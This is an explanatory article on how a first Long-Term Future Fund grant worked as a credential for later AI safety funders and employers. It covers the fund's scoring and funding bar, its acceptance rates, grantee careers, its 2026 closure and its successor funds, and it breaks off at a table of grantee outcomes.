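# A First Long-Term Future Fund Grant as a Credential for Later AI Safety Funders and Employers

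## What the Long-Term Future Fund was and why its small grants could serve as credentials

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that made small grants from 2017 to 2026. In its later years it mainly funded AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. Many of its grantees were individuals starting careers in that field, and a grant paid for some months of their work. Even after the money ran out, later funders and employers could look up the grant, which gave them a reason to think that somebody who knew the field had checked the applicant.

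### The unknown applicant

Most people who apply for research money or a research job have someone to vouch for them, such as a supervisor or a former employer. An independent researcher in AI safety often has nobody, or only someone from another field. A physics supervisor, for example, can vouch for someone's physics but will probably have little to say about their plan for making AI systems safe.

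John Wentworth, who quit a data science job in late 2018 and won a first research grant about a year later, described working as an independent researcher in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). "Independent" there means self-employed and usually without a ready-made research agenda. Wentworth thought that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, suits such researchers well because the field has no settled framework and needs people to propose new ones. But the lack of a framework also makes newcomers hard to judge. Without shared methods to check the work against, readers can't tell whether it is good until the researcher explains the choice of problem and tools.

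Wentworth advised making both plans and skills *legible*, so that a stranger could judge them from the available evidence. A physicist whose research plan exists only in a notebook is not legible to an AI safety funder, however able, but could become so by posting the plan with worked examples. Wentworth also passed on a rough model from Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, of how people got alignment grants from the fund. Successful applicants usually had at least one of three things: an application that showed a grasp of the problem and a real strategy (which was rare), a reference from someone the managers trusted, or public writing that showed the same grasp. Wentworth expected newcomers to depend mainly on public writing.

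The fund wanted some evidence it could judge an applicant by before it paid anything, so successful applicants were rarely complete unknowns. Wentworth does not make this argument, but a grant could still save other people effort. Reading a stranger's posts closely takes hours and considerable expertise. A funder or employer short of time or expertise could start from the fact that the LTFF's managers had already looked at the applicant.

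A grant is a *signal*, meaning an observable fact that changes a reasonable person's estimate of something they can't see directly. If an employer finds in the fund's public database that a stranger received a stipend for research on the inner workings of neural networks, the employer has some reason to think better of that stranger's research ability. How much better depends on how the fund's managers chose which applicants to fund.

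### The fund and its managers

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA is a charity that supports the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Anyone could apply to the fund at any time, without an introduction. Wentworth reported spending about a day on each application and getting a decision in roughly a month. By September 2023, the median wait was still about a month, but the average had reached two months.

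According to EA Funds, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants over its lifetime, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $42,000 each on average. Its busiest period on record was the year from March 2022 to March 2023, when it received 878 applications and funded 263 of them, about three in ten, at an average of $34,600. Those 263 grants make up nearly a third of the fund's lifetime total.

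The people who made the decisions mostly had other jobs. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, a public question session that Linch Zhang opened for the fund, introduced four of them. Zhang was a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Habryka ran the organisation behind LessWrong, the forum where much alignment research first appears. Asya Bergal, the chair, worked at Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in the area, and Caleb Parikh led EA Funds. One manager estimated that the fund had the equivalent of about 1.5 full-time staff in total, for some 250 grants a year.

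In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), Parikh wrote that the fund had largely relied, as a deliberate bet, on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted grantees to do and only a minority of it on grants. This helps explain why an approval might interest an employer. A working researcher, or someone who deals with researchers daily, has at least some chance of telling whether a research idea is good, whereas a general philanthropic officer may only be able to check that the budget adds up. But the arrangement left the managers few hours for each application.

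One manager led the evaluation of each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and colleagues could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average met a threshold. In practice, this threshold served as the fund's *funding bar*, the expected value per dollar below which a funder declines an application at a given time. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then rose to 2.5, and rose again to 2.9 in the summer of 2023, when donations were low and applications were unusually numerous and good. An application with an average score of 2.3 would therefore have received a grant in early 2022 but not in late 2023.

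Zhang described an applicant near the funding bar as a late undergraduate or recent graduate of a top university, with some evidence of interest and above-average competence but nothing exceptional. The applicant asks for a stipend to do independent research, but the proposal does not much excite the fund managers. Zhang thought the median such application fell just above the bar of early 2022 and a bit below the bar that replaced it.

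### Why the LTFF often came first

When the fund started, few others made AI safety grants. By 2021 there were alternatives, but Wentworth still called the LTFF the best grantmaker for independent alignment research. In 2023 the fund named the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightspeed Grants and Manifund among the other funders in its area. It believed it had made more small grants over the previous year than any other funder with similar aims.

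The obvious alternative funder was Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025. A participant in the 2023 question session asked why it did not fund the LTFF's best applicants itself. One of the LTFF's managers answered that Open Philanthropy was not set up for the volume. This manager guessed that its team for longtermist community building (longtermists give great weight to how the far future goes) made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, which is roughly a third as many per staff member as the LTFF made. Another manager supposed that Open Philanthropy made about as many longtermist grants as the LTFF, but that its grants were 10 to 20 times as large. A respondent who worked at Open Philanthropy added that it had no open application round for hands-on AI safety research at the time, and estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's better-rated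 applicants also applied to its programmes.

Small grants are awkward for a large institution because someone has to read the proposal and arrange the payment whether the sum is $25,000 or $500,000. The manager who spoke of volume expected that if LTFF grantees had gone to Open Philanthropy instead, most would have waited many months or received a quick note encouraging them to try funders such as the LTFF. This is partly why unknown researchers got their first grants from the LTFF.

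The two funders were also less separate than their division of labour suggests. Historically, about 40% of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, which in 2023 was adding two dollars for every dollar other donors gave. Bergal also linked them by chairing the LTFF while working at Open Philanthropy, although one LTFF manager said this had helped less than one might naively think.

### Money to learn and money to produce

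LTFF grants to individuals were mostly stipends, given for different purposes. A *career-transition grant* gives someone money to live on while learning a new field or testing their fit for it. A research grant pays for a defined piece of work.

To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh sampled real applications in 2023, and Zhang blended them into fictional but representative grants. One is a plain career-transition grant: $7,500 to help a physics PhD student move into AI safety over four months. Another is plainly for research, $120,000 for a year in which someone with a machine-learning doctorate develops a new way of interpreting language models. Many cases sit in between. The list includes a cybersecurity graduate at $50 an hour, who would both learn about AI safety and do original research. (The fund also considered translations, workshops and conference travel, which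 have little bearing on anyone's credentials as a researcher.)

A research grant should produce a paper or code, which a later reader of the grantee's CV can assess largely without regard to who funded it. A career-transition grant may leave no record except the grant itself, so the reader has to rely more on the fund managers' judgement of the grantee's promise.

In one of the fictional cases, an applicant with a computer science doctorate has already had a grant to learn about machine-learning safety "without substantial results" and now wants $85,000 to spend a year on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act. Zhang and Parikh placed this grant among those that the fund would make only if its bar went back down to 2.0. The failed first attempt did not rule the applicant out, but the fund would have rejected the application at its bar of 2.9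 at the time.

Most of the researchers in these examples hold a degree or are working towards one, often a doctorate. This is some evidence that the typical grantee was not a self-taught outsider, but many of them lacked a record in AI safety.

### The closure

On 11 August 2026, EA Funds announced that the LTFF would close. Parikh, by then its head, gave the reasons but noted that the other managers might not share all of them. Other grantmakers now ran high-volume programmes in technical AI safety, including career-transition grants, and employees of AI companies had billions of dollars to give away. Parikh thought that dedicated staff were best suited to processing many small grants, but that full-time grantmakers had too little contact with research and with building organisations to form deep views of their own. Parikh considered the ability to notice underrated ideas scarcer than evaluators'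 time. The managers also had other projects that seemed more valuable to them.

The last reason directly affects individual researchers. CEA carried the legal risk for the fund's actions, and Parikh said that complications arose with grants to individuals, grants to for-profit companies, and grants for work close to policy advocacy. Parikh had begun to let CEA's constraints influence what to consider, and called this a reasonable tradeoff for CEA but not one Parikh wanted to make.

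About $3.7 million remained. The managers decided to spend roughly $2.8 million on existing LTFF applications and longtermist projects, and to give roughly $0.9 million as a seed grant to a new fund at CEA, the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). They did not pass on the LTFF's name. Parikh argued that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that a new team under the old name would start with a reputation it had not earned.

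### Where a first-time applicant can go now

Much of the $2.8 million was to be distributed through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka launched in 2026, with the LTFF putting about $2 million into a first round of $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators on the platform rank the projects they would fund. Each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them, and donors who want the same project split its cost in proportion to what they are giving away. Nobody can veto a grant, so a project needs only one convinced evaluator with a donor behind them. The LTFF averaged scores, which meant that one manager's favourite could be rejected because colleagues were lukewarm.

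Individuals can apply, and the form has four required parts, which applicants can keep editing after they submit. For an individual whose work counts as charitable, the platform arranges fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers the money. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, payments to Russia and India are close to impossible. By default, every funder and evaluator on the platform can read an application, which could itself help an unknown researcher become known. Funders and evaluators decide whether to publish the grant, so a stranger may not always be able to look it up.

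Lightcone Commons had decided its first round by mid-November 2026, according to the platform's front page. Habryka plans a round every three months, and people who applied after 23 August can expect an answer around 23 January 2027. Some donors also give chosen individuals a budget to make grants immediately. Habryka hopes that in later rounds these grants will give most successful applicants at least part of their money within one or two weeks.

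TAIF is closer to the LTFF in form. Anyone can apply at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical grant range of $10,000 to $150,000. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, heads the full-time team that makes the decisions, with Parikh as an adviser. TAIF will publish its grants in a database unless the work requires privacy.

But Lundin's team argues that the field already has plenty of support for finding and training people, including upskilling grants, and far less for starting organisations. TAIF can still fund training for researchers, but someone who wants six months to find out whether alignment research suits them seems less central to it than they were to the LTFF. The seed grant is also small, enough for fewer than thirty grants of the LTFF's 2022–23 average size, and the team is trying to raise several times more.

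EA Funds promised to publish a first quarterly report on TAIF before the end of 2026, with performance figures and an account of what the fund had supported. As of early December, it had apparently not done so. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds: Transformative AI Fund* lists the fund as open to donations but not as a recommended programme, because Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it.

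## How a grantee turns a first grant into later funding or a job

### Before the grant

Wentworth told newcomers to write in public because it was their most likely way to get a first grant. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, Wentworth also expected posts and comments to lead eventually to acquaintances in the field, and the replies to teach the writer how to explain a plan. So over time, public writing tends to give the writer all three of the ways in that Habryka described: a clear application, a trusted reference and visible online work. This can be slow because experienced researchers ignore most posts that don't look promising to them, although Wentworth thought they were much more likely to comment if the writer messaged them and asked.

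A grantee may already be well known in the field before applying. In the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 recommendations, Habryka proposed $30,000 for Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks on LessWrong, devised a way to limit an AI system's side effects, and recently worked on it with DeepMind's safety team. Tegan McCaslin, who got $30,000 in the same round to research AI forecasting and strategy, had just left the research group AI Impacts and had spent several years in the community that works on existential risk. Habryka counted this in McCaslin's favour because an equally skilled outsider would need a few years to show that people could trust them.

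Insiders already thought well of both researchers. The grants put that opinion on record, along with Habryka's reasons, where a stranger could find it.

Other grantees were new even to the managers. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, then a guest manager, explained a $2,491 grant to Marc-Everin Carauleanu for writing about what the evolution of altruism might teach alignment researchers. Carauleanu had little record in AI safety, and none of the managers knew much about the applicant. Hubinger liked the proposal, came away from a conversation with Carauleanu with a good impression, and accepted a somewhat lower bar because the grant was small. An outsider would learn more from this approval than from Turner's because they had less earlier evidence to judge Carauleanu by, but the managers had also risked much less on it.

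### Four routes to the next opportunity

A first grant can help the grantee in four ways. Later funders and employers may take the approval itself as a good sign. The money pays for work that they can judge. The grantee may meet people who can act as references, and the fund knows the grantee better if they apply again.

There is little evidence that approval alone helps a grantee get later funding or a job. Grantmakers sometimes give weight to each other's decisions. Daniel Eth, another guest manager in 2021, took a matching grant from the Canadian government as a sign of competence when assessing BugSeq, a company that analyses genetic sequencing data. But a company with government funding is a different case from an individual with an LTFF grant. In the same report Bergal, as an employee of Open Philanthropy, warned readers not to take an LTFF grant as a sign that Open Philanthropy was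 more likely to fund the recipient. This was a disclaimer, and Open Philanthropy's staff may have given LTFF grants some weight anyway, but a grantee couldn't count on it.

The case that funded work helps a grantee get hired is stronger than the case that the grant itself does. In a public question session with the Long-Term Future Fund (2020), Adam Gleave, then one of the fund's managers, said that employers are rightly cautious about hiring because firing people hurts morale and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. As a result, they often don't hire people who might be excellent but might also disappoint. A period of paid independent research can "derisk the grantee" by giving them a more substantial portfolio to show. On this account, employers would judge the portfolio and have little reason to care who paid for it.

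Contacts are harder to trace to the grant. EA Funds argues, in its case for TAIF, that a funder who has seen many similar projects can introduce grantees to people and tell them what usually goes wrong. The LTFF sometimes forwarded applications to other funders, but Gleave said it had no systematic programme for helping grantees find more money. Gleave had wondered about "demo days", at which start-ups present to investors, but wasn't sure there were enough funders to make them worthwhile. Grantees could also have useful contacts before they received a grant. Adam Shimi, who received $60,000 in 2021 for a year of alignment research, had about an hour a week of informal mentoring from Hubinger, but the two had been working together since mid-2020.

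Grantees had to send the fund progress reports, and if they asked for more money, the managers evaluated their past work in detail. Gleave said the bar for renewals tended to be higher than for first grants. The fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but not to renew them once they clearly had failed. A first grant could therefore count against a grantee seeking renewal, because the managers knew how it had gone.

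Some of that knowledge remains available after the fund's closure. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, some of the managers plan to keep making grants part-time through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. A former grantee who applies there may meet an evaluator who remembers their work. TAIF's new team doesn't remember that work itself, but it can ask Parikh about it.

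### The grantmakers' case

In 2024, while arguing that donors should keep the LTFF going, Zhang wrote that many people now doing productive work on existential risk owed a sizeable part of their career start to the fund. Zhang suggested that readers try thinking of people they respect in the field, especially junior ones, and searching for their names together with the fund's.

The search starts from people who succeeded, so it may find many grants even if grantees were no more likely to succeed than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people try to enter the field and the fund pays 400 of them. Later 100 of the 1,000 are doing respected work, including 40 grantees. Anyone searching those 100 names would find 40 grants, even though the success rate was one in ten for both grantees and everyone else.

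Zhang also described participants in MATS, a training programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Usually more than two-thirds of each cohort applied to the LTFF, many with competitive applications. A grant let them do useful research straight away and build more of a track record while they applied for jobs. By then Zhang expected the fund to support fewer people at the very start of their careers, and more who already had some training or had succeeded in another field. For a MATS graduate, the LTFF grant was a second credential, and employers could also ask the mentor about the graduate's work.

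Eevee (2024), in *Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, asked how to apply for effective altruism (EA) funding for an independent AI safety project. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that such projects are fairly unlikely to produce research that matters when the researcher has no track record. In his view, most of the benefit comes from gaining skill and finding out whether the work suits them, which can lead to a job or to better projects later. But Nanda thought that people usually learn best by sincerely trying to do good research, so the choice of project still matters.

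Bergal made a similar argument from the funder's side in 2020. If the fund pays a smart person to test their fit for AI safety and they turn out to be good at it, the fund has in some sense paid for a lifetime of good research. This is a very large return on a small stipend, but it assumes the person would not have entered the field anyway.

### Three careers

Turner already had a teaching assistantship in 2019 and wanted the grant to spend more time on alignment. Turner received another $30,000 in September 2020, for work on when and why AI designs would seek power, and a third $30,000 in April 2021. By the time of the second grant, Turner had published *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts that explains the research on side effects to non-specialists.

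In 2019 Habryka doubted that research on side effects would solve the core problems of alignment, and would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large, without endorsements from other researchers. By 2020 Habryka was still sceptical but substantially more open to the approach. In 2021 Habryka investigated little further, having studied the first two applications in much more detail, and cited several researchers who had found Turner's work valuable. Turner's case is therefore evidence that both a grantee's work and the fund's existing knowledge of the grantee can lead to more funding.

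McCaslin's grants show how a funder can move from betting on a person to judging their output. Habryka had read only a little of McCaslin's research in 2019 and said that it was not the reason for the grant, which was meant to give McCaslin time to find the right place to work. Habryka added that a second application for solo research would get a much closer reading. By 2021 McCaslin had received two LTFF grants and asked for a third, of $80,401. Eth supported it mainly because of the work from the first two, a report comparing primate and bird brains and a draft comparing biological evolution with neural network training. Eth had some doubt that working alone was best for McCaslin.

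Wentworth stayed independent and received several more grants after the first in late 2019, including $35,000 in April 2021 to test whether AI systems tend to form the same concepts as people. Four of the six managers gave that application the highest possible score. Hubinger was excited about the project but would have supported Wentworth regardless, arguing that people who have already done good research should have "a sort of tenure". In November 2021, Wentworth expected to make about $90,000 for the year.

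In all three cases, the first grant led to more money from the same fund. The LTFF's reports list what the fund paid for, so they are more useful for tracking renewals than for tracking jobs.

It is also hard to say how much difference the grants made. Turner had a doctoral place and a collaboration with DeepMind before the first payment, and Wentworth had spent about a year without a salaried job before getting any grant. Able, determined people are more likely both to win grants and to do well without them, so some of the fund's grantees would have succeeded without the money. Gleave wrote in 2021 that most talented researchers find money for a PhD elsewhere, and that the fund's grants to doctoral students had probably most often just let them start sooner. A fairer test would compare applicants who scored just above the funding bar with those just below it, since the two groups should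 have been about equally promising.

### What the grantee can choose

An applicant first has to decide whether to seek a grant at all. Parikh, who also replied to Eevee, liked applications that explained why a grant was better than a programme, an internship or a job, or that admitted it was worse but said the applicant wasn't ready for the alternatives yet. Parikh also advised applying to several funders, having a concrete plan, however basic, and mentioning any trial run, such as studying the subject unpaid.

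A structured programme is probably a better start than a grant for most newcomers who can get into one. It comes with a mentor who can later write a reference, whereas a grantee may have no supervisor. Zhang admitted that being a grantee was often quite a poor experience. Gleave thought it was hard to do great work alone, but was more positive about Shimi's year of independent research because Shimi had a doctorate, met Hubinger regularly and wanted to join an organisation eventually. Some other fund managers worried more about bad incentives in academia and established organisations, and were more willing to fund independent work. A grant makes more sense for someone who has finished a programme or whose idea doesn't fit one.

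Grantees could also ask for anonymity. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. Some people have good reasons, such as not wanting a public tie to effective altruism while their plans are uncertain. But anonymity prevents strangers from finding out on their own that the fund approved the grant. An anonymous grantee still has the work and the contacts, is still known to the fund's managers, and can tell an employer about the grant in private.

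A grantee can also publish work before the money runs out. Eth thought that McCaslin's research had received less attention than it deserved and advised posting unfinished work more widely, for instance on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers could comment on it and learn what McCaslin was doing. Habryka noticed in 2019 that alignment researchers did not seem to have commented on the projects from AI Safety Camp, a training event, perhaps because most were in formats that took a long time to engage with, such as code repositories. So a grantee with code to show should probably write a short, readable account of it as well.

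Someone on a six-month grant who publishes nothing until the last month will have to apply for further money before anyone can read the results, because a new application can take months. The LTFF's median response time was about a month, but some applicants waited much longer, and Lightcone Commons plans a round only every three months.

On a CV, a grantee should list the fund, the year, the grant's purpose, and the work that came out of it. "Long-Term Future Fund, 2022: six-month stipend to study interpretability" is fine if true, but "Research endorsed by the Long-Term Future Fund" may not be true. Habryka wrote that Turner's first grant endorsed the way Turner went about research, not the research direction, and McCaslin's first grant wasn't based on a close reading of the research either. A grantee also shouldn't claim Open Philanthropy's approval just because it supplied much of the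 LTFF's money.

### From grant to grant

A first grant can also lead to a string of others and no job. ElliotTep (2024), in *Maybe let the non-EA world train you*, called this "limping from grant to grant". In 2017, someone who failed to get a job at an effective altruist organisation would soon have needed other work. By 2024, a three-month grant and a few small contracts a year could keep a frugal graduate going indefinitely. ElliotTep thought it reasonable for busy funders to bet on the small chance that a beginner would turn out to be exceptional. But most beginners won't be, and meanwhile they miss the steady feedback and growing responsibility of an ordinary job. After unsuccessful trials at two organisations in the movement, ElliotTep spent three years at a fairly ordinary non-profit and then received several good offers. That is one person's experience, and ElliotTep accepted that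 a grant or two might get some people noticed and hired.

Gleave had already given the best reply in 2020, arguing that AI safety had too few jobs for the people who could do them, and that AI doctoral programmes were rejecting even extremely talented applicants whom they would have admitted a few years earlier. A rejection was therefore weak evidence that someone lacked ability, and a grant could support people who fell slightly short of the hiring bar but would probably clear it within a few years. This is a good argument for a first grant and perhaps a second. But Gleave was hesitant about many people working independently for the long term, and hoped that organisations would grow fast enough to hire them.

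One commenter on ElliotTep's post compared short grants to academic postdocs, saying that one is normal and two are fine, but that someone who still hasn't found a permanent position after that should also look at other kinds of job. In *ryancarey's shortform*, Ryan Carey put more of the blame on funders, saying that even highly capable people normally got about 12 months of funding at a time. Carey argued that grants of two to five years would give them some security and let them plan further ahead. Longer grants would help people who have already proved themselves, but giving one to a beginner would mean committing several years' money before seeing any of their work.

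Wentworth chose to live on successive grants and did well, but by 2021 had a body of work that several fund managers and other researchers rated very highly. Someone whose third application rests on much the same evidence as the first is in a weaker position and should probably apply for jobs too.

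## What an approval showed about the applicant

A reader who sees an LTFF grant on a CV can infer that the fund's managers thought it was worth the money at the time. To infer much about the grantee, the reader also needs to know how closely the managers looked and what they hoped the grant would achieve.

### Who looked at an application

In the September 2023 question session, two managers described the process differently within a few hours of each other. Zhang said about two or three evaluators rated each application. Habryka said one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then sanity-checked the result. Eth added that more people tended to look at an application if it was close to the funding bar or if the decision was especially important, for example because the grant was large.

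The first two answers are compatible if Zhang counted the chair's check as an evaluation. Bergal, who did the checking, gave an account closer to Habryka's when she announced in 2023 that she was stepping down as chair. She said that by default only one manager looked at most applications, and that she then checked them, taking longer when the manager was new. So a typical approval from that period probably reflects one person's judgement and a shorter look by somebody else. An obviously good applicant may have had less scrutiny than a doubtful one.

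The managers had little time for each application. Parikh said that between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund evaluated more than 1,000 applications and recommended more than 300 grants, worth about $13 million. According to Bergal, managers generally worked 3 to 10 hours a week. If a full-time year is 1,800 hours, the fund's 1.5 full-time equivalents would have had about three hours for each of the 878 applications of 2022–23, including correspondence. Managers could reject some applications almost immediately, which left more time for the rest, but that was still only enough for a careful reading and perhaps a call, not a thorough check of an applicant's research.

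A few years earlier, in 2020, the fund had received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Bergal thought that as these numbers grew and discussion of grants dwindled, the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She had no particular reason to think the grants had got worse, and most of her regrets were about slow and unreliable replies to applicants. But she had also stopped requiring detailed public reports, so a stranger looking up a later grant may find only a line in a database.

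The fund's managers also changed. Gleave and Hubinger, for example, both joined as permanent managers and left during Bergal's time. This matters if Parikh was right, in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement, that its track record mostly reflected particular people's judgement. One former manager, replying to Bergal, said that managers had very little time or training for the work but a fair amount of power. This manager had grown sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. If that criticism is fair, some approvals are as much evidence of the applicant's connections as of their ability.

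### What the managers were betting on

A manager could approve an application without expecting the project to achieve much. Eth said in the question session that for many people near the funding bar, the main expected benefit was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research. Eth guessed that funding an alignment researcher who was only just worth funding cost about $100,000 a year, equivalent to a lump sum of $1 million at a 10% discount rate. Eth thought a decent number of people might be worth ten times as much as such a researcher, and a rare few a hundred times.

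Suppose someone asks for $50,000 and has a one-in-fifty chance of becoming a researcher worth $10 million, but will otherwise produce nothing useful. (These odds are invented.) The chance is worth $200,000, or $180,000 after subtracting the expected cost of paying the researcher later. If the applicant couldn't get started without the money, the fund should make the grant, even though it will most likely fail. So an employer shouldn't read an approval as a prediction of success.

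For the same reason, managers could fund an applicant even if they doubted the plan. In the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explained a grant of $40,680 to Gabriel Mukobi for nine months of a master's degree at Stanford. Some managers were sceptical of his proposed research directions, but didn't consider this critical for a grant meant to build skills. They thought he was better than the median MATS graduate near the funding bar at finding his own direction and motivating himself. An employer could learn more from that comparison than from the grant alone.

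Approval also depended on a project's cost. The fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computing power for a first technical project in AI safety, partly because the project was cheap and tractable. The same evidence about an applicant might not have been enough for a year's stipend.

The managers sometimes disagreed about applications they approved. When Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety, asked for $99,330, the lead evaluator was strongly in favour, but two other managers who looked closely were unconvinced. The application passed on a vote. Zhang and colleagues said the managers generally leaned towards funding an application when one of them was very excited and the others were more neutral, because they thought excitement was more likely than mild consensus to identify the rare great success. This reduced the effect of averaging scores.

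Sometimes the crucial judgement came from outside the fund. Zhang, the main evaluator of a $17,000 grant for research on the security of new biotechnologies, relied more than he would have liked on an academic in the field and another biosecurity researcher. They were probably better judges than Zhang, but an employer would have been wrong to assume that a fund manager had personally understood the work.

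### Applicants near the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (Zhang and Parikh, 2023) gives some idea of who was approved and who narrowly wasn't. It groups invented grants by how much money the fund would need before making them. Even with only $100,000 to spend over six months, the fund might have given a highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD graduate $55,000 to look for new ways advanced AI models fail. At the bar of 2.5, it might also have given a gifted recent master's graduate $75,000 to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher. A junior software engineer who wanted $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution fell below even the old bar of 2.0.

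The software engineer doesn't look obviously weaker than the master's graduate from a one-line description. But Zhang and Parikh warned that they had left out much of what they knew about each applicant's quality and fit with the project, which strongly influenced real decisions. The scores wouldn't show which applicant was stronger either. Managers scored precisely only near the threshold, because they mainly wanted to decide whether an application would clear it. They had no reason to work out which of two applicants well above it was better.

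In November 2023 the fund published a list of fictionalised applications that it had narrowly rejected. One was from an engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies who wanted $50,000 to spend six months moving into technical AI safety. Another was from a researcher with two workshop papers whose previous LTFF grant had been fairly successful. By the following June the bar had fallen, and Zhang and colleagues told donors to treat the list as grants the fund would narrowly accept in the next few months. The engineer could have been rejected in the autumn and funded in the summer with the same qualifications.

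Zhang placed a recent graduate with nothing exceptional on their CV just above the bar of early 2022. A year later, the applicants near the bar had longer records. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024) describes a researcher who wanted $60,000 for six months' work on deception in language models, and who had already published in major machine-learning venues and expanded a technical volunteering programme from 20 people to more than 150. Another applicant, with a full-time industry job and publications of their own, wanted $6,000 to do interpretability research at weekends.

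The examples suggest that borderline grantees in 2024 had usually achieved more than those in early 2022, but the evidence is weak. The managers chose and fictionalised the examples partly to persuade donors to give, and the 2024 list doesn't show which applications were approved. The fund's approval also adds less to what an employer knows about the newer grantees, because the employer can already see that someone has published in a major venue.

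### A bar that moved with the money

Zhang says that in 2021 and 2022 the LTFF tried, to some degree, to use the same funding bar as other longtermist funders, which in practice meant matching Open Philanthropy's. An approval from those years therefore meant roughly that an LTFF manager thought the grant was as good a use of money as the weakest grants Open Philanthropy was making.

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a large source of money for this kind of work. The fund raised its bar, and its managers later calculated that they would have rejected 28% of their earlier 2022 grants under the new bar, assuming their scores were consistent over time.

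By the summer of 2023 the fund was also short of cash. It had been spending about $1 million a month that spring and had just under $1 million in reserve in early July. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that were above their bar. At least one applicant from that April heard nothing for months despite sending two emails. So some people met the fund's standard but had neither the money nor a grant to put on a CV, at least until the fund raised more.

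The worst of the shortage was brief. By 13 September, Zhang and Parikh, posting as Linch and calebp (2023), reported in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now* that donations and Open Philanthropy's matching had brought in about $3.3 million. Zhang no longer considered the fund very short of money for the next six months. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the bar had peaked around then and had since fallen back to roughly its early 2023 level. An applicant approved in September 2023 had probably cleared a higher bar than one approved the following spring, but someone who knew only the year of the grant couldn't tell whether it was approved before or after the peak.

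The later move away from beginners was a separate change. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (Zhang, 2024) explained that other organisations now offered courses and mentoring, and that employers had become willing to hire junior researchers earlier. The fund could therefore turn down a beginner in 2024 because a better route existed, a reason that had little to do with its finances.

At the end of 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund announced a trial return to fixed rounds, partly to recalibrate its thresholds. Grant terms could also change for administrative reasons. In February 2025 a commenter on the announcement (Long-Term Future Fund, 2024) quoted a rule from the application page that no grant could run beyond 31 August 2025. A short stipend from that spring therefore doesn't indicate that the managers doubted the grantee.

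### Acceptance rates

The latest acceptance rate in the fund's payout reports appears to cover May 2023 to March 2024, when the fund approved 159 of 825 applications, or 19.3%, by Zhang and colleagues' count. Excluding applications that the managers rejected without a full evaluation, the rate was 23.7%. In the year to March 2023 it had been 30%.

The later grantees may have been better, and an invented example shows how. Suppose that 20% of applicants are strong, meaning that they would do good research if funded. The managers fund 60% of the strong applicants and 22.5% of the others. Out of 1,000 applicants, they fund 120 strong ones and 180 others, an approval rate of 30%, which is about the real rate for 2022–23. Of these 300 grantees, 40% are strong. Learning that an applicant received a grant should therefore raise an employer's estimate of the chance that the applicant is strong from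 20% to 40%.

Now suppose the bar rises, and the managers fund only 50% of strong applicants and 11.25% of the others. They make 190 grants, 100 of them to strong applicants, so about 53% of grantees are strong. They also reject 20 more strong applicants than before, and 12% of the rejected applicants are strong, compared with 11% under the lower bar. In this example, raising the bar makes a grant better evidence of ability and a rejection slightly weaker evidence against it.

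The acceptance rate can't supply these inputs. If the managers had funded 30% of applicants at random, only 20% of grantees would have been strong. If they had recognised every strong applicant, they would have funded all 200 along with 100 others, and two-thirds of grantees would have been strong. An employer needs to know how much more likely strong applicants were than the rest to get funded, and the published totals don't separate the two groups.

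The mix of applications can also change. If the fund in the first case receives another 579 applications, all hopeless, and rejects them, its acceptance rate falls from 30% to 19%, but the grantees are the same people. This is a realistic worry. A fund manager who gave figures of about 196 grants from 911 applications in 2023 attributed part of the drop in the success rate to more spam, and mentioned homeless shelters as an example of irrelevant applicants. The manager also said that FTX's Future Fund had accepted only about 4% of applications in 2022, with a bar that was, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's in 2023. Similarly, the LTFF's rate of 16% in 2020 doesn't show that its grantees that year were better than those of 2022–23.

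To fill in the missing numbers, someone would have to follow both successful and rejected applicants for several years and judge their work by the same standard.

### How the grantees turned out

The most systematic public follow-up of the fund's applicants covers only those who received grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, so every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each one on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, but generally didn't contact them. He aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a fraction of the effort.

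Sempere sorted 23 of the 28 grants by how well they had gone and left out the other five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---:|---:|
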